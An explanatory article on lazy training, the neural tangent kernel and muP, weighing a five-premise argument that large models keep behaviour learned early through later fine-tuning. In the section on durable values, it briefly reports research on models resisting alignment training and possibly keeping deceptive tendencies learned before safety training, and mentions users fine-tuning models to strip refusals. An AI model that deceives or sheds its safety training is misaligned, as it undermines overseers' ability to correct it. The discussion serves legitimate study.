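# Lazy training, the neural tangent kernel and how far fine-tuning changes wide networks

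## Wide networks, fine-tuning and the claim that large models keep what they learned

In lazy training, a neural network's outputs change enough to fit the training data while its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, barely move from their starting values. The name comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018). Theorists had already noticed that very large networks could reach zero training error "with their parameters hardly varying". The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes this kind of training mathematically.

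The theory matters for language models because developers train them in stages. If large networks learn lazily, a later stage may leave most of what an earlier stage produced in place, and this effect may grow with model size. Whether that follows depends on what "in place" means.

### Networks and how they learn

A neural network takes an input x (an image, or text turned into numbers), passes it through a series of layers and returns an output f(x). Each layer consists of units, which each compute a weighted sum of the numbers they receive from the previous layer and apply a nonlinear function σ to the sum. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The number of units in a layer is its width, n, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

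A very small network already has all the parts that matter. It has one number as input, one hidden layer and one number as output:

f(x) = b₁σ(a₁x) + b₂σ(a₂x) + … + bₙσ(aₙx)

The a's and b's are the weights. The n values σ(aᵢx) are the hidden features of the input x, and together they are called its representation. The b's make up the last layer, called the readout, which computes the output from these features. In a language model, the readout turns the features of the text so far into a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Changing the b's changes how much each existing feature contributes to the output, whereas changing the a's changes the features themselves.

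Training from scratch starts with random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps:

θ(next) = θ(now) − η∇L(θ(now))

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which scales each step. The residual is the gap between an output and its target. The steps shrink to zero as the residuals do.

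Language models go through this procedure several times. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, mostly on web pages, uses 90 to 95 percent of the computation that goes into the base model. Mid-training uses the rest, on better documents and on synthetic material meant to improve weak areas such as mathematics. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example answers to instructions, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Fine-tuning is the general term for training that starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones, usually on far less data.

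### Kernels, and why width can make training lazy

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are. One way to get a kernel is to compare the hidden features a network computes for the two inputs. The online explainer *neural tangent kernel* (2026) does this for a layer of random ReLU units. Among inputs of equal magnitude, pairs that point in similar directions get a higher value, because most of the units that respond to one input also respond to the other.

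Two inputs are similar under the NTK if a small training step on one also changes the network's output on the other. Formally, the kernel is an inner product of two gradients. This makes it useful for studying how fine-tuning on some inputs changes a network's outputs on others.

In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linearized model, a first-order approximation around the starting weights, and the kernel stays nearly fixed throughout training. In the rich regime, the hidden features change substantially, which researchers also call feature learning. The two regimes tend to produce different solutions. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a lazy network as equivalent to a predictor built on a fixed kernel, while a rich one often comes to rely on low-dimensional or sparse representations. Karkada (2024),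 in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats lazy and rich as the ends of a scale, on which the designer of a wide network chooses a point by setting the initial weights and learning rates.

The wider the network, the less each weight has to change to produce the same change in output. Suppose the readout weights of the small network above are drawn at random with a typical size of 1/√n, so that the typical size of the output does not depend on the layer's width. Suppose also that training has to raise the output by 1 on an input for which every hidden feature equals 1. With 100 units, adding 0.01 to each readout weight is enough, and since their typical size is 0.1, each changes by about a tenth. With 10,000 units, the addition is 0.0001 to weights of typical size 0.01, a change of about one hundredth. The a's change even less, because each affects the output only through its small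 b, so the hidden features hardly change either. *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel*, another explainer, gives the same intuition that each unit has to change very little because the change in output is spread over many units. It adds that the result requires initial weights of that particular size, and that with smaller ones the network does not approach the lazy regime as it widens.

### Five senses of "unchanged"

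A claim that later training leaves a model unchanged could refer to any of five things.

- The weights: how far they end up from their values before the later training, usually in proportion to their size.
- The kernel: whether a training step on one input still has the same effect on other inputs as it had at the start.
- The hidden features: whether the network still computes the same activations from a given input.
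- Behaviour on the new data: the outputs on the examples in the fine-tuning set. These nearly always have to change, since that is the purpose of the exercise.
- Behaviour elsewhere: the outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning did not target. Unintended changes here go by the name of spillover.

A model's kernel can stay constant while its weights change. In ordinary linear regression, where f(x) = w·x, the kernel is x·x′, which does not contain the weights, so w can change by any amount without altering it. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) states the general rule that a model's tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights. Outputs can also change substantially when each weight barely moves, as in the wide-layer example, where ten thousand tiny adjustments added up to a full unit of change.

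A more extreme example is reversing the sign of every b in the small network, which negates every output but leaves the representation of every input unchanged. Real fine-tuning does nothing so crude, but the example shows that a fixed representation does not by itself determine what a model does.

The questionable inference that matters most for safety is that small weight changes leave behaviour elsewhere unaltered. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, describes and then disputes the intuition that a model with far more weights than it needs should absorb a local edit without side effects, especially when the edit changes the weights only slightly.

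### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case for durable behaviour in large models goes as follows, the last premise being its conclusion.

1. Larger models are wider, and wider networks train more lazily.
2. Fine-tuning that starts from pretrained weights is lazy too.
3. Lazy training leaves the representation alone and only adjusts a readout.
4. If the representation stays the same, so do the model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across many inputs, such as honesty or the refusal of dangerous requests.
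5. Behaviour that earlier training put into a model therefore resists later training, and resists it more as models grow.

In this form the argument is a reconstruction. The parts come from different writers, who had different purposes.

The most familiar part of the claim is that larger networks train more lazily, moving less from their starting point. The blog post *DL models are secretly linear* (2023) mentions this in passing as one of several possible reasons why the insides of networks might be close to linear. Its optimism about AI safety rests on the hope that linear representations will be easy to read and control, and it makes no claim about dispositions that outlast fine-tuning. The theoretical literature states the link between size and laziness more narrowly. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* says that "certain" networks become linear in their weights as width increases,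 and denies that all large models do.

The main source for the second premise, that fine-tuning is lazy, is *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023). In it, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues asked whether the NTK, first developed for networks with random starting weights, also describes the fine-tuning of pretrained language models. *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization* cites the constant kernel of sufficiently wide networks to support a linearized account of fine-tuning, in a setting where a penalty keeps the weights near their pretrained values. The idea also circulates informally. Under the forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a reader asked whether one can think of fine-tuning as movement in the tangent space around the pretrained network, and was told yes.

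The first two premises are hard to combine. If width alone made all training lazy, pretraining would be lazy too, and a wide network would finish it with roughly the features it had at random initialization. The forum post gives the example of a car detector, which would have to be present at initialization, something its author thinks extremely unlikely. Such a network would have no learned representation for fine-tuning to preserve. The argument needs rich pretraining followed by lazy fine-tuning in the same network at the same width, so something other than width has to explain the change. Plausible explanations are that fine-tuning uses small learning rates and small datasets, and that a pretrained model often starts close to the desired outputs.

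The theory gives good support to the claim that representations stay fixed in the lazy infinite-width limit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that weights and hidden representations change only negligibly in this limit, while the small changes add up to a substantial change in the output. The second half of premise 3, that training "only adjusts a readout", is an interpretation of this result. The theory as Simon and colleagues state it does not confine the change to the last layer, though that is the obvious place to look for the source of the new outputs.

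The step from representations to dispositions has the least mathematical support. The closest published idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Supporters point out that a thousand examples, changes to a small fraction of the weights, or a well-designed prompt alone can be enough to adapt a model. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. To clarify the dispute, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on it. Under this definition,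 the hypothesis is that for many hard tasks a short program is enough if it has access to the pretrained weights.

This hypothesis supports premise 4 less than it seems to, because it concerns what a model can do rather than its dispositions, which are what it tends to do. If a prompt or a thousand examples is enough to turn a text predictor into a polite assistant, then the model's conduct has changed easily while its knowledge has stayed. A defender of the argument would have to show that honesty belongs with the knowledge rather than the conduct.

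### Size is also depth and data

Premise 1 treats "larger" and "wider" as near synonyms. Actual model families grow in several dimensions at once, as Walsh and colleagues' figures for OLMo 2 show. The number in each model's name is how many billions of weights it has. Hidden size, a common measure of a language model's width, is the length of the vector that one layer passes to the next.

| Model | Hidden size | Layers | Training tokens |
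|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 4.05 trillion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5,120 | 40 | 5.6 trillion |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 6.6 trillion |

The largest model has more than four times as many weights as the smallest, but its hidden size is only a quarter greater. The 13B and 32B models have the same hidden size. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the successor family, which has the same hidden sizes as OLMo 2 at 7B and 32B. Such models also have other widths. Each layer of OLMo 2 7B contains a wider inner layer of 11,008 units, and Simon and colleagues list other dimensions that can grow, including the number and size of attention heads (the parts that relate one token to others). A theorem about a single width n does not determine which of these quantities n should stand for.

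Added depth may offset the effect of added width. In the same forum discussion, someone asked whether feature learning should fade as ordinary networks scale up. The reply was that networks usually get deeper as well as wider, and that they approach the NTK limit only if the ratio of depth to width approaches zero. In OLMo 2, the hidden size divided by the number of layers is 128 for the 7B and 13B models and 80 for the 32B. The 32B model therefore has the highest ratio of depth to width and, by this rough measure, is the furthest of the three from the lazy limit.

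The 32B model was also pretrained on over 50% more tokens than the 7B, so if it retained some behaviour more strongly, the longer pretraining could be the cause. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that resistance to alignment grows with both model size and the amount of pretraining data.

### Durable values, good or bad

Developers have reason to hope that the conclusion is true, because they would like to give a model good values early and have those values survive later training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examines this for compassion for animals, which its experiments instil through mid-training. It calls mid-training a plausible path to durable values, provided that later training does not compete with those values for the same representations. This proposal rests on one base model with 8 billion weights and one mid-training corpus.

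The same durability would be a problem if what the model learned early was harmful. *Language Models Resist Alignment* uses "elasticity" for models' tendency to hold on to the pretraining distribution and lose their alignment training when they are trained further. In the talk *Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs*, Ji connects this return to the pretraining distribution with the emergence of deceptive behaviour. On this view, a model that learned to deceive before its safety training might still tend to deceive afterwards.

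The argument's implications for safety training depend on which stage counts as "earlier". Safety training usually comes near the end, after pretraining, so the argument implies that it should have little effect. But it comes before any fine-tuning of the finished model by a customer, or by a malicious user trying to strip out its refusals, so the argument also implies that it should hold. Someone who relies on premise 5 to conclude that safety training will hold also has to accept that it should have had little effect on the pretrained model, and so has to explain how it changed the model's dispositions at all.

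## How the neural tangent kernel describes training when weights barely move

The neural tangent kernel follows from a first-order approximation of the network and one step of gradient descent, neither of which requires a wide network. Width only affects whether the kernel stays the same from one training step to the next.

### From a gradient step to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on an input x, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. For a small change in the weights, the first-order Taylor expansion gives the new output approximately:

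f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the output on x changes with that weight. These entries are the tangent features of x. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The right-hand side is the linearized model. It is linear in the weights but usually not in x, because the tangent features can depend nonlinearly on x.

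*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives the tangent features for a network with one hidden layer. In the small network of the previous section, with input weights aᵢ and readout weights bᵢ, the entry for bᵢ is the hidden feature σ(aᵢx). The entry for aᵢ is bᵢxσ′(aᵢx), where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function σ. The tangent features therefore include the hidden features and a second set of numbers, one for each input weight.

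Now suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared residuals, and write rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) for the residual on training example i, whose target is yᵢ. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δθ = η(r₁∇f(x₁) + r₂∇f(x₂) + …)

Each example moves the weights along its own tangent features, in proportion to its residual. Inserting this change into the Taylor expansion gives the change in output on any input x, whether or not x is in the training set:

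Δf(x) ≈ η(K(x, x₁)r₁ + K(x, x₂)r₂ + …), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel. If K(x₁, x₁) = 2 and K(x, x₁) = 1, then a step on x₁ that raises the output there by 0.1 also raises the output on x by 0.05. If K(x, x₁) = 0, the step doesn't change the output on x.

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel in three lines, then lists three reasons it looks hopeless to work with. The kernel is a sum over all the weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. It is random because the starting weights are random, and it changes during training because the weights change. This change in the kernel separates rich training from lazy training. In the limit of very small steps, the formula for Δf is exact for every network at every moment, in both regimes. The lazy regime adds only the condition that K keeps its starting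 value.

### A constant kernel turns training into regression

For a training set of N examples, the kernel values between all pairs form an N × N matrix, also written K. If this matrix stays constant, the list r of all residuals changes at each step by a fixed rule:

r(next) = (I − ηK) r(now)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The weights do not appear in the rule, so one can compute the whole course of training before it begins. The *Pre-Strings Lectures* criticize this as odd, because with a frozen kernel nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its outputs evolve.

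The eigenvectors of K are patterns of residuals across the training set that keep their shape during training and only shrink. After t small steps, a pattern with eigenvalue λ has been multiplied by about e^(−ηλt). *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which introduced the kernel, reports the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern, which is close to a uniform shift of all the outputs, shrinks about 42 times as fast as the second. Patterns with small eigenvalues are often noisier, which is a reason to stop training early.

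If all the eigenvalues are positive, the residuals go to zero and the trained network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) · K⁻¹(y − f₀)

where f₀(x) is the starting output on x, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and y − f₀ lists the starting residuals. This is the formula for kernel regression. The output on a new input is its starting output plus a weighted sum of the corrections that the training examples needed, and the kernel alone determines the weighting. With a single training example the added term is simply r₁K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁).

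A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that in the linearized model, gradient descent with the same learning rate for all weights finds the solution whose weights are closest to the starting ones. This limits only how far the weights move, and by the formula with k(x), the output on other inputs can still change by a large amount.

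### What the infinite-width theorems prove

Whether the kernel stays constant depends on the network. Jacot and colleagues answered the question for fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. They used the NTK parametrization, drawing all weights from a standard normal distribution and multiplying the sum that enters each unit by 1/√n, where n is the width of the previous layer.

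They first prove that, at the start of training, the kernel approaches a fixed function as the hidden layers widen. This function depends on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the particular random draw, because the kernel averages over more and more units and the law of large numbers applies. They then prove that in the same limit the kernel stays at this value throughout training, assuming a smooth nonlinear function, infinitesimal steps, a finite dataset and a fixed training time. The proof sends the layer widths to infinity one after another. In a numerical check with networks of widths 500 and 10,000, the narrower network's kernel grew visibly within 200 steps, while the wider one's hardly changed.

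Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that a wide network follows its own linearized model during training. When the loss is squared error, the linearized model's weights and outputs have an explicit formula at every time. The paper's main theorem requires a learning rate below a threshold that depends on the kernel's eigenvalues. At such a rate, the difference between the network's outputs and the linearized model's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows, and so does the difference between the current kernel and the starting one. The total distance the weights travel stays bounded as the width grows. All three bounds hold however long training lasts.

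They also measured how far the weights moved in real networks with three hidden layers, trained for about 131,000 steps on 128 images of digits. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers. A wide convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer (the convolutional counterpart of width) also stayed close to its linearized model when trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. These conditions were favourable because Lee and colleagues chose learning rates small enough for the theory to apply. The mismatch between the networks and their linearized models grew with the size of the dataset and shrank with width.

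Language models use a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. When the target puts all the probability on one token, the loss approaches zero only as the network's scores go to infinity, so the weights keep moving and eventually leave the lazy regime. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that wide networks stay lazy under cross-entropy if training penalizes distance from the starting weights or if the targets give every class some positive probability. In both cases, the gap to the linearized model again shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Ordinary next-token training puts all the target probability on one token and usually has no such penalty, so neither case covers it if training continues indefinitely.

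These theorems describe networks as their width approaches infinity. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, worked out how much width one such guarantee requires, with a proof verified in Lean. The result covers a two-layer network with a smooth activation function, squared loss and an initial output of zero.

The proof has to avoid circular reasoning, because the kernel stays nearly constant if the weights move little, the weights move little if the residuals shrink quickly, and the residuals shrink quickly if the kernel stays nearly constant. It considers the first time the weights could leave a small region around their starting values, and shows that the residuals shrink too quickly before then for the weights to get that far. Each unit's weights move by at most an amount of order 1/√n.

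For 16 training examples, Zhu's guarantee requires a width of at least about 2.5 × 10¹⁵, whereas OLMo 2 7B has a hidden size of 4,096. This width is sufficient but not necessary, since Lee and colleagues saw nearly linear training with one or two thousand units per layer. The proven bounds therefore show that training becomes lazier as width grows under the NTK parametrization, but they cannot establish whether a particular language model is wide enough to be lazy.

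### A network small enough to solve by hand

In a network without any nonlinear function, one can work out the movement of the weights exactly:

f(x) = (1/√n)(a₁w₁x + a₂w₂x + … + aₙwₙx)

In this network, the w's are the input weights, the a's are the readout weights, and the hidden features of x are the values wᵢx. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues studied the same network in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) because its training steps have exact formulas. All 2n weights are initially drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the starting output is zero, which we can arrange by creating the units in pairs with equal w's and opposite a's. The only training example has input x = 1 and target 1.

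The derivative of the output at x = 1 is wᵢ/√n with respect to aᵢ, and aᵢ/√n with respect to wᵢ. Squaring these and adding them up gives the kernel:

K(1, 1) = (a₁² + … + aₙ² + w₁² + … + wₙ²)/n ≈ 2

The value is about 2 at any large width, because there are 2n squares and each averages 1. The length of the gradient is the square root of this value, √2. Moving the weights a short distance d in the steepest direction therefore raises the output by √2 × d. Training has to raise the output by 1, so the weights must move 1/√2, or about 0.71.

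This calculation does not depend on the width. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* shows more generally that the weights move a distance of at least the residual divided by the largest norm the gradient reaches. As long as the gradient stays bounded, a network must therefore move its weights some minimum distance to fit new data, however many weights it has.

The distance becomes small only relative to the weights. Treated as a single vector, the starting weights have length √(2n), which is about 14 at n = 100 and 141 at n = 10,000. A movement of 0.71 is 5% of the first and 0.5% of the second. The table gives the results of training with very small steps, for starting weights whose squares sum to exactly 2n. For comparison, its last column gives the typical output change when the weights move the same distance in a random direction.

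| Width n | Distance moved | Relative to starting weights | Kernel after training (2 at start) | Output change | Output change from a random move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 5% | 2.01 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.5% | 2.0001 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 0.05% | 2.000001 | 1 | 0.0007 |

The last two columns differ because gradient descent changes the weights so that every unit moves the output in the same direction. It changes each aᵢ by about wᵢ/(2√n) and each wᵢ by about aᵢ/(2√n), so unit i's contribution to the output grows by about (aᵢ² + wᵢ²)/(2n). This increase is never negative and averages 1/n, so the increases from n units add up to 1. If the weights moved randomly, about half of the units' contributions would change in the negative direction, and most of the total would cancel.

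The kernel also gives the change in output on inputs outside the training set. Here K(x, 1) is about 2x, so the output on x = 3 goes from 0 to 3. At a width of 10,000, changing the weights by half a percent moves the output on x = 3 three times as far as the output on the training input, x = 1.

This holds only if the learning rate is small enough. Lewkowycz and colleagues showed that wide networks of this kind train lazily below a learning rate of 2/K, which is 1 in the example. Somewhat above this threshold, the error first grows, and then the kernel falls by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the width increases.

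*On the linearity of large non-linear models* attributes the kernel's constancy not to the small movement of the weights but to the second derivative of the output with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the gradient changes and shrinks as 1/√n. Small movement isn't enough to keep the kernel constant, as the example shows when its output is passed through the function tanh, which squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. If the target is now tanh(1), or about 0.76, the weights follow the same path as before and move the same 0.71. But the kernel is now multiplied by the squared slope of tanh, taken at the output before tanh is applied, and this factor falls from 1 to about 0.18 during training. The kernel therefore loses more than four fifths of its value at every width, even though the relative movement of the weights is as small as before.

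### Laziness comes from scale

Width is one way to make training lazy. Chizat and colleagues argued that the general cause is the scale of the model, which designers often set without meaning to. Their reasoning compares two effects of a single gradient step: the fraction by which the loss falls and the fraction by which the model's gradient changes. If the first is much larger, the loss can fall most of the way before the gradient has changed noticeably. For squared loss this leads to a criterion that one evaluates at the starting weights:

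κ = (size of the residual) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)² ≪ 1

In the worked example, the residual is 1, the second derivative has size 1/√n and the first derivative squared is 2. So κ is 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 at n = 100 and 0.005 at n = 10,000. These values match the relative movements in the table. The criterion is sufficient for laziness but not necessary. It depends only on the model's behaviour near its starting weights, so in principle one can also apply it to a pretrained network, where a small starting residual would favour laziness.

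The simplest way to lower κ is to multiply the model's output by a large number α. Both derivatives then grow in proportion to α, and because the criterion divides the second derivative by the square of the first, that ratio falls as 1/α. The starting output has to be zero or close to it, since otherwise the residual grows with α and cancels this reduction.

A model can train lazily without being wide. Consider a model with only two weights, f = α(aw − 1), where a and w both start at 1 and the target is 1. With α = 1, training has to bring the product aw to 2, so each weight rises to 1.41 and the kernel doubles. With α = 100, the product only has to reach 1.01, so each weight rises by 0.5% and the kernel by 1%. Relative to their starting values, these weights move as little as those of the earlier network with 10,000 units.

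Chizat and colleagues proved that the same happens in any sufficiently smooth model whose starting output is zero. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α and differ from the linearized model's weights by an amount of order 1/α², so as α grows, the gap shrinks even relative to the movement. In the two-weight model with α = 10, each weight moves by 0.0488 where the linearized model predicts 0.05, a gap of 0.0012. At α = 100, the movement is about a tenth as large and the gap about a hundredth. If training continues indefinitely, the gap is still at most of order (log α)/α², provided the loss is strongly convex, as squared error is, and the model has enough weights to fit any targets.

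The two explanations of laziness partly conflict. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* argues that rescaling does not describe the networks Jacot and colleagues studied, because their initial output is not zero and is not multiplied by a large α. In those networks, κ is small because the ratio of derivatives shrinks with width while the residual stays about the same size. This seems to be the right mechanism for those networks, but wider networks are not always lazier, because the ratio shrinks with width only for some output multipliers.

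For two-layer networks, Chizat and colleagues show that κ is of order at most 1/√n + 1/(ns), where n is the number of hidden units and s is the number that multiplies the sum over them. With s = 1/√n, both terms vanish as the network widens, but with s = 1/n the second term stays at 1 at every width, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. In the worked example with s = 1/n, the weights do move by about 47% of their starting length, however wide the network is. The maximal update parametrization extends this scaling to deeper networks. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the regime of a very wide network depends on initialization scale and learning rate as well as width. Premise 1, that wider networks train more lazily, therefore needs a condition on how initialization scale and learning rate change as models grow.

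### Early experiments on the cost of laziness

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training works well. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network to imitate a smaller one with three hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs. The error on new inputs grew as the network widened when the multiplier was 1/√n, but stayed close to zero when it was 1/n.

They then trained VGG-11, a convolutional network for image recognition, on CIFAR-10 with α from 1 to 10⁷. Accuracy dropped considerably as α increased, then levelled off. At high α, nearly all the ReLU units responded to the same images after training as before, a sign that the network was close to its linearized model. They also widened VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18, another standard image network, sevenfold to test whether greater width would make lazy training more accurate.

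| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy (α = 10 million) | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, lazy (α = 10 million) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

These results come from image networks of 2018 and 2019 that started from random weights. They are good evidence that such networks were not lazy when they performed well, but weaker evidence that fixed features are useless, because the lazy networks failed even to fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a few of the kernel's eigenvalues being far larger than the rest, which makes most patterns of residuals shrink very slowly. Other methods with fixed features did much better on the same images, with test accuracies of 82.3% and 84.2%.

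Lee and colleagues' convolutional network did stay close to its linearized model, but that does not contradict these findings. They asked whether the linear approximation can be accurate, and chose the width and learning rate accordingly, whereas Chizat and colleagues asked whether networks tuned for accuracy train that way. Chizat and colleagues accept that standard networks become lazy as all their layers become infinitely wide, and say only that the networks that perform well are far from this limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, likewise treats the original theorems as describing one precise regime, not as claiming that all useful networks are in it.

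## Why greater width does not always mean less feature learning

Premise 1, that wider networks train more lazily, holds under the NTK parametrization. But some other ways of widening a network let its hidden features change as much at a width of a million as at a width of a hundred. Whether the premise holds for large models therefore depends on how their developers scale them.

### What a parametrization fixes

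Anyone who widens a network from 100 units per layer to 10,000 also has to decide how large the initial weights should be, whether to multiply a layer's output by a constant, and what learning rate to use. A parametrization expresses these choices as powers of the width n. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) describes a large family of parametrizations with three kinds of exponent. Each layer's weights are its trainable numbers multiplied by n^(−a), the trainable numbers start with a typical size of n^(−b), and the learning rate is proportional to n^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ between layers.

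Different choices of exponents can produce the same training. Raising a layer's a and lowering its b by the same amount leaves the initial output unchanged but shrinks the gradient, which has the same effect as lowering that layer's learning rate. This is why muP appears in the literature in several forms, some with a constant learning rate and some with one that grows with width.

In its simplest form, muP differs from the NTK parametrization in only two places, as Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. Suppose the network multiplies the readout's weighted sum by α/√n, where α is the output scale from the previous section. The kernel is then proportional to α², so the learning rate must be proportional to 1/α² to make the output change at the same speed at every width. One step changes each hidden feature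 in proportion to the learning rate times α/√n:

change in hidden features ∝ (1/α²) × (α/√n) = 1/(α√n)

With α = 1, which gives the NTK parametrization, this change shrinks as 1/√n. With α = 1/√n, which gives muP, the width cancels.

| | NTK parametrization | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to n |
| Size of the output before training | about the same at every width | shrinks as 1/√n |
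| Change in each hidden feature | shrinks as 1/√n | about the same at every width |

In both columns, the initial weights come from a standard normal distribution. The tiny initial output under muP does no harm, because the residual starts about as large as the target.

### The two-layer example with 1/n

The linear network from the previous section shows the difference exactly. With the new multiplier it is

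f(x) = (1/n)(a₁w₁x + a₂w₂x + … + aₙwₙx)

The learning rate is now proportional to n, and everything else stays as before, including the single training example with input 1 and target 1.

During training, each aᵢ changes at a rate proportional to wᵢ, and each wᵢ at a rate proportional to aᵢ. The solution is

aᵢ(now) = aᵢ cosh s + wᵢ sinh s, and wᵢ(now) = wᵢ cosh s + aᵢ sinh s

where aᵢ and wᵢ on the right are the starting values and s measures how far training has gone. The output on x = 1 is sinh(2s), so training ends when sinh(2s) = 1, at s ≈ 0.44. By then each weight equals 1.10 times its own starting value plus 0.46 times that of its partner. Relative to their starting length, the weights have moved √(0.10² + 0.46²), which is the 47% given in the previous section. The hidden features wᵢx have changed by the same proportion, and the kernel has grown by 41%.

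None of these numbers depends on the width n. With the multiplier 1/√n, the weights follow the same equations, but training ends when sinh(2s) = 1/√n, which happens earlier in wider networks. This is why the relative movement in the earlier table shrank with width.

Both trained networks compute f(x) = x, although training changed the hidden features of only one of them, by almost half. This exact agreement is specific to linear networks with a single input number. But premise 1 is false as a general statement about width, because the same increase in width makes one of these networks lazier but not the other.

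### Feature learning or a fixed kernel, but not both

Yang and Hu classified the whole family by what happens as the width goes to infinity. They set aside unstable parametrizations, in which hidden features or outputs grow without bound, and trivial ones, in which the output never changes. For the rest, a, b and c determine an exponent k, and training changes the last hidden layer's features by an amount of order n^(−k). If k = 0, the features still change at infinite width, but if k is positive, the change vanishes and the outputs follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel. Stability rules out negative values of k, so every stable, non-trivial limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The NTK parametrization has k = 1/2 and muP has k = 0. muP is called "maximal update" because every layer also receives the largest updates it can without making the network unstable.

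A network can follow a fixed kernel while its features change, so the result is not true by definition. This happens in a two-layer linear network if only the hidden layer trains. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the nonlinear function is tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU. It also assumes a fully connected network, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which computes each step from a small sample of the data), and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. Networks trained for longer can fall outside the classification. For example, the networks that Lewkowycz and colleagues studied can leave the kernel regime at large learning rates, but the number of steps they need grows with the logarithm of the width.

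Yang and Hu prove that if a new task requires a new readout, a network pretrained in the kernel limit does no better after fine-tuning than one that started from random weights, even if fine-tuning adjusts all its layers. This is the most important consequence for the argument about durable behaviour, and it makes precise the first section's point that lazy pretraining would leave fine-tuning nothing to preserve.

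They also tested the two limits on Word2Vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. In the NTK limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the muP limit, cities and states formed separate groups. As finite networks got wider, their performance on word analogies came closer to that of the muP limit, so here greater width went with better learned features.

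### The richness scale

The scale from lazy to rich training runs from the NTK parametrization to muP. Karkada derives it informally from a three-layer linear network by imposing three requirements: the output must change at a speed that does not depend on width, every layer's change must help reduce the loss, and every layer's own weights must contribute noticeably to the change in its features. If the hidden features also start at an ordinary size, the only remaining choice is how much they change during training. The exponent k expresses this choice and can take any value from 1/2 to 0. Beyond the NTK end, the initial outputs grow without limit as width increases, and beyond the muP end, training becomes unstable.

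The table shows the relative change in hidden features, n^(−k), for several points on the scale. Real networks also have constant factors, which the table sets to 1.

| Exponent k | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (NTK end) | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1/4 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 1/8 | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 0 (muP end) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

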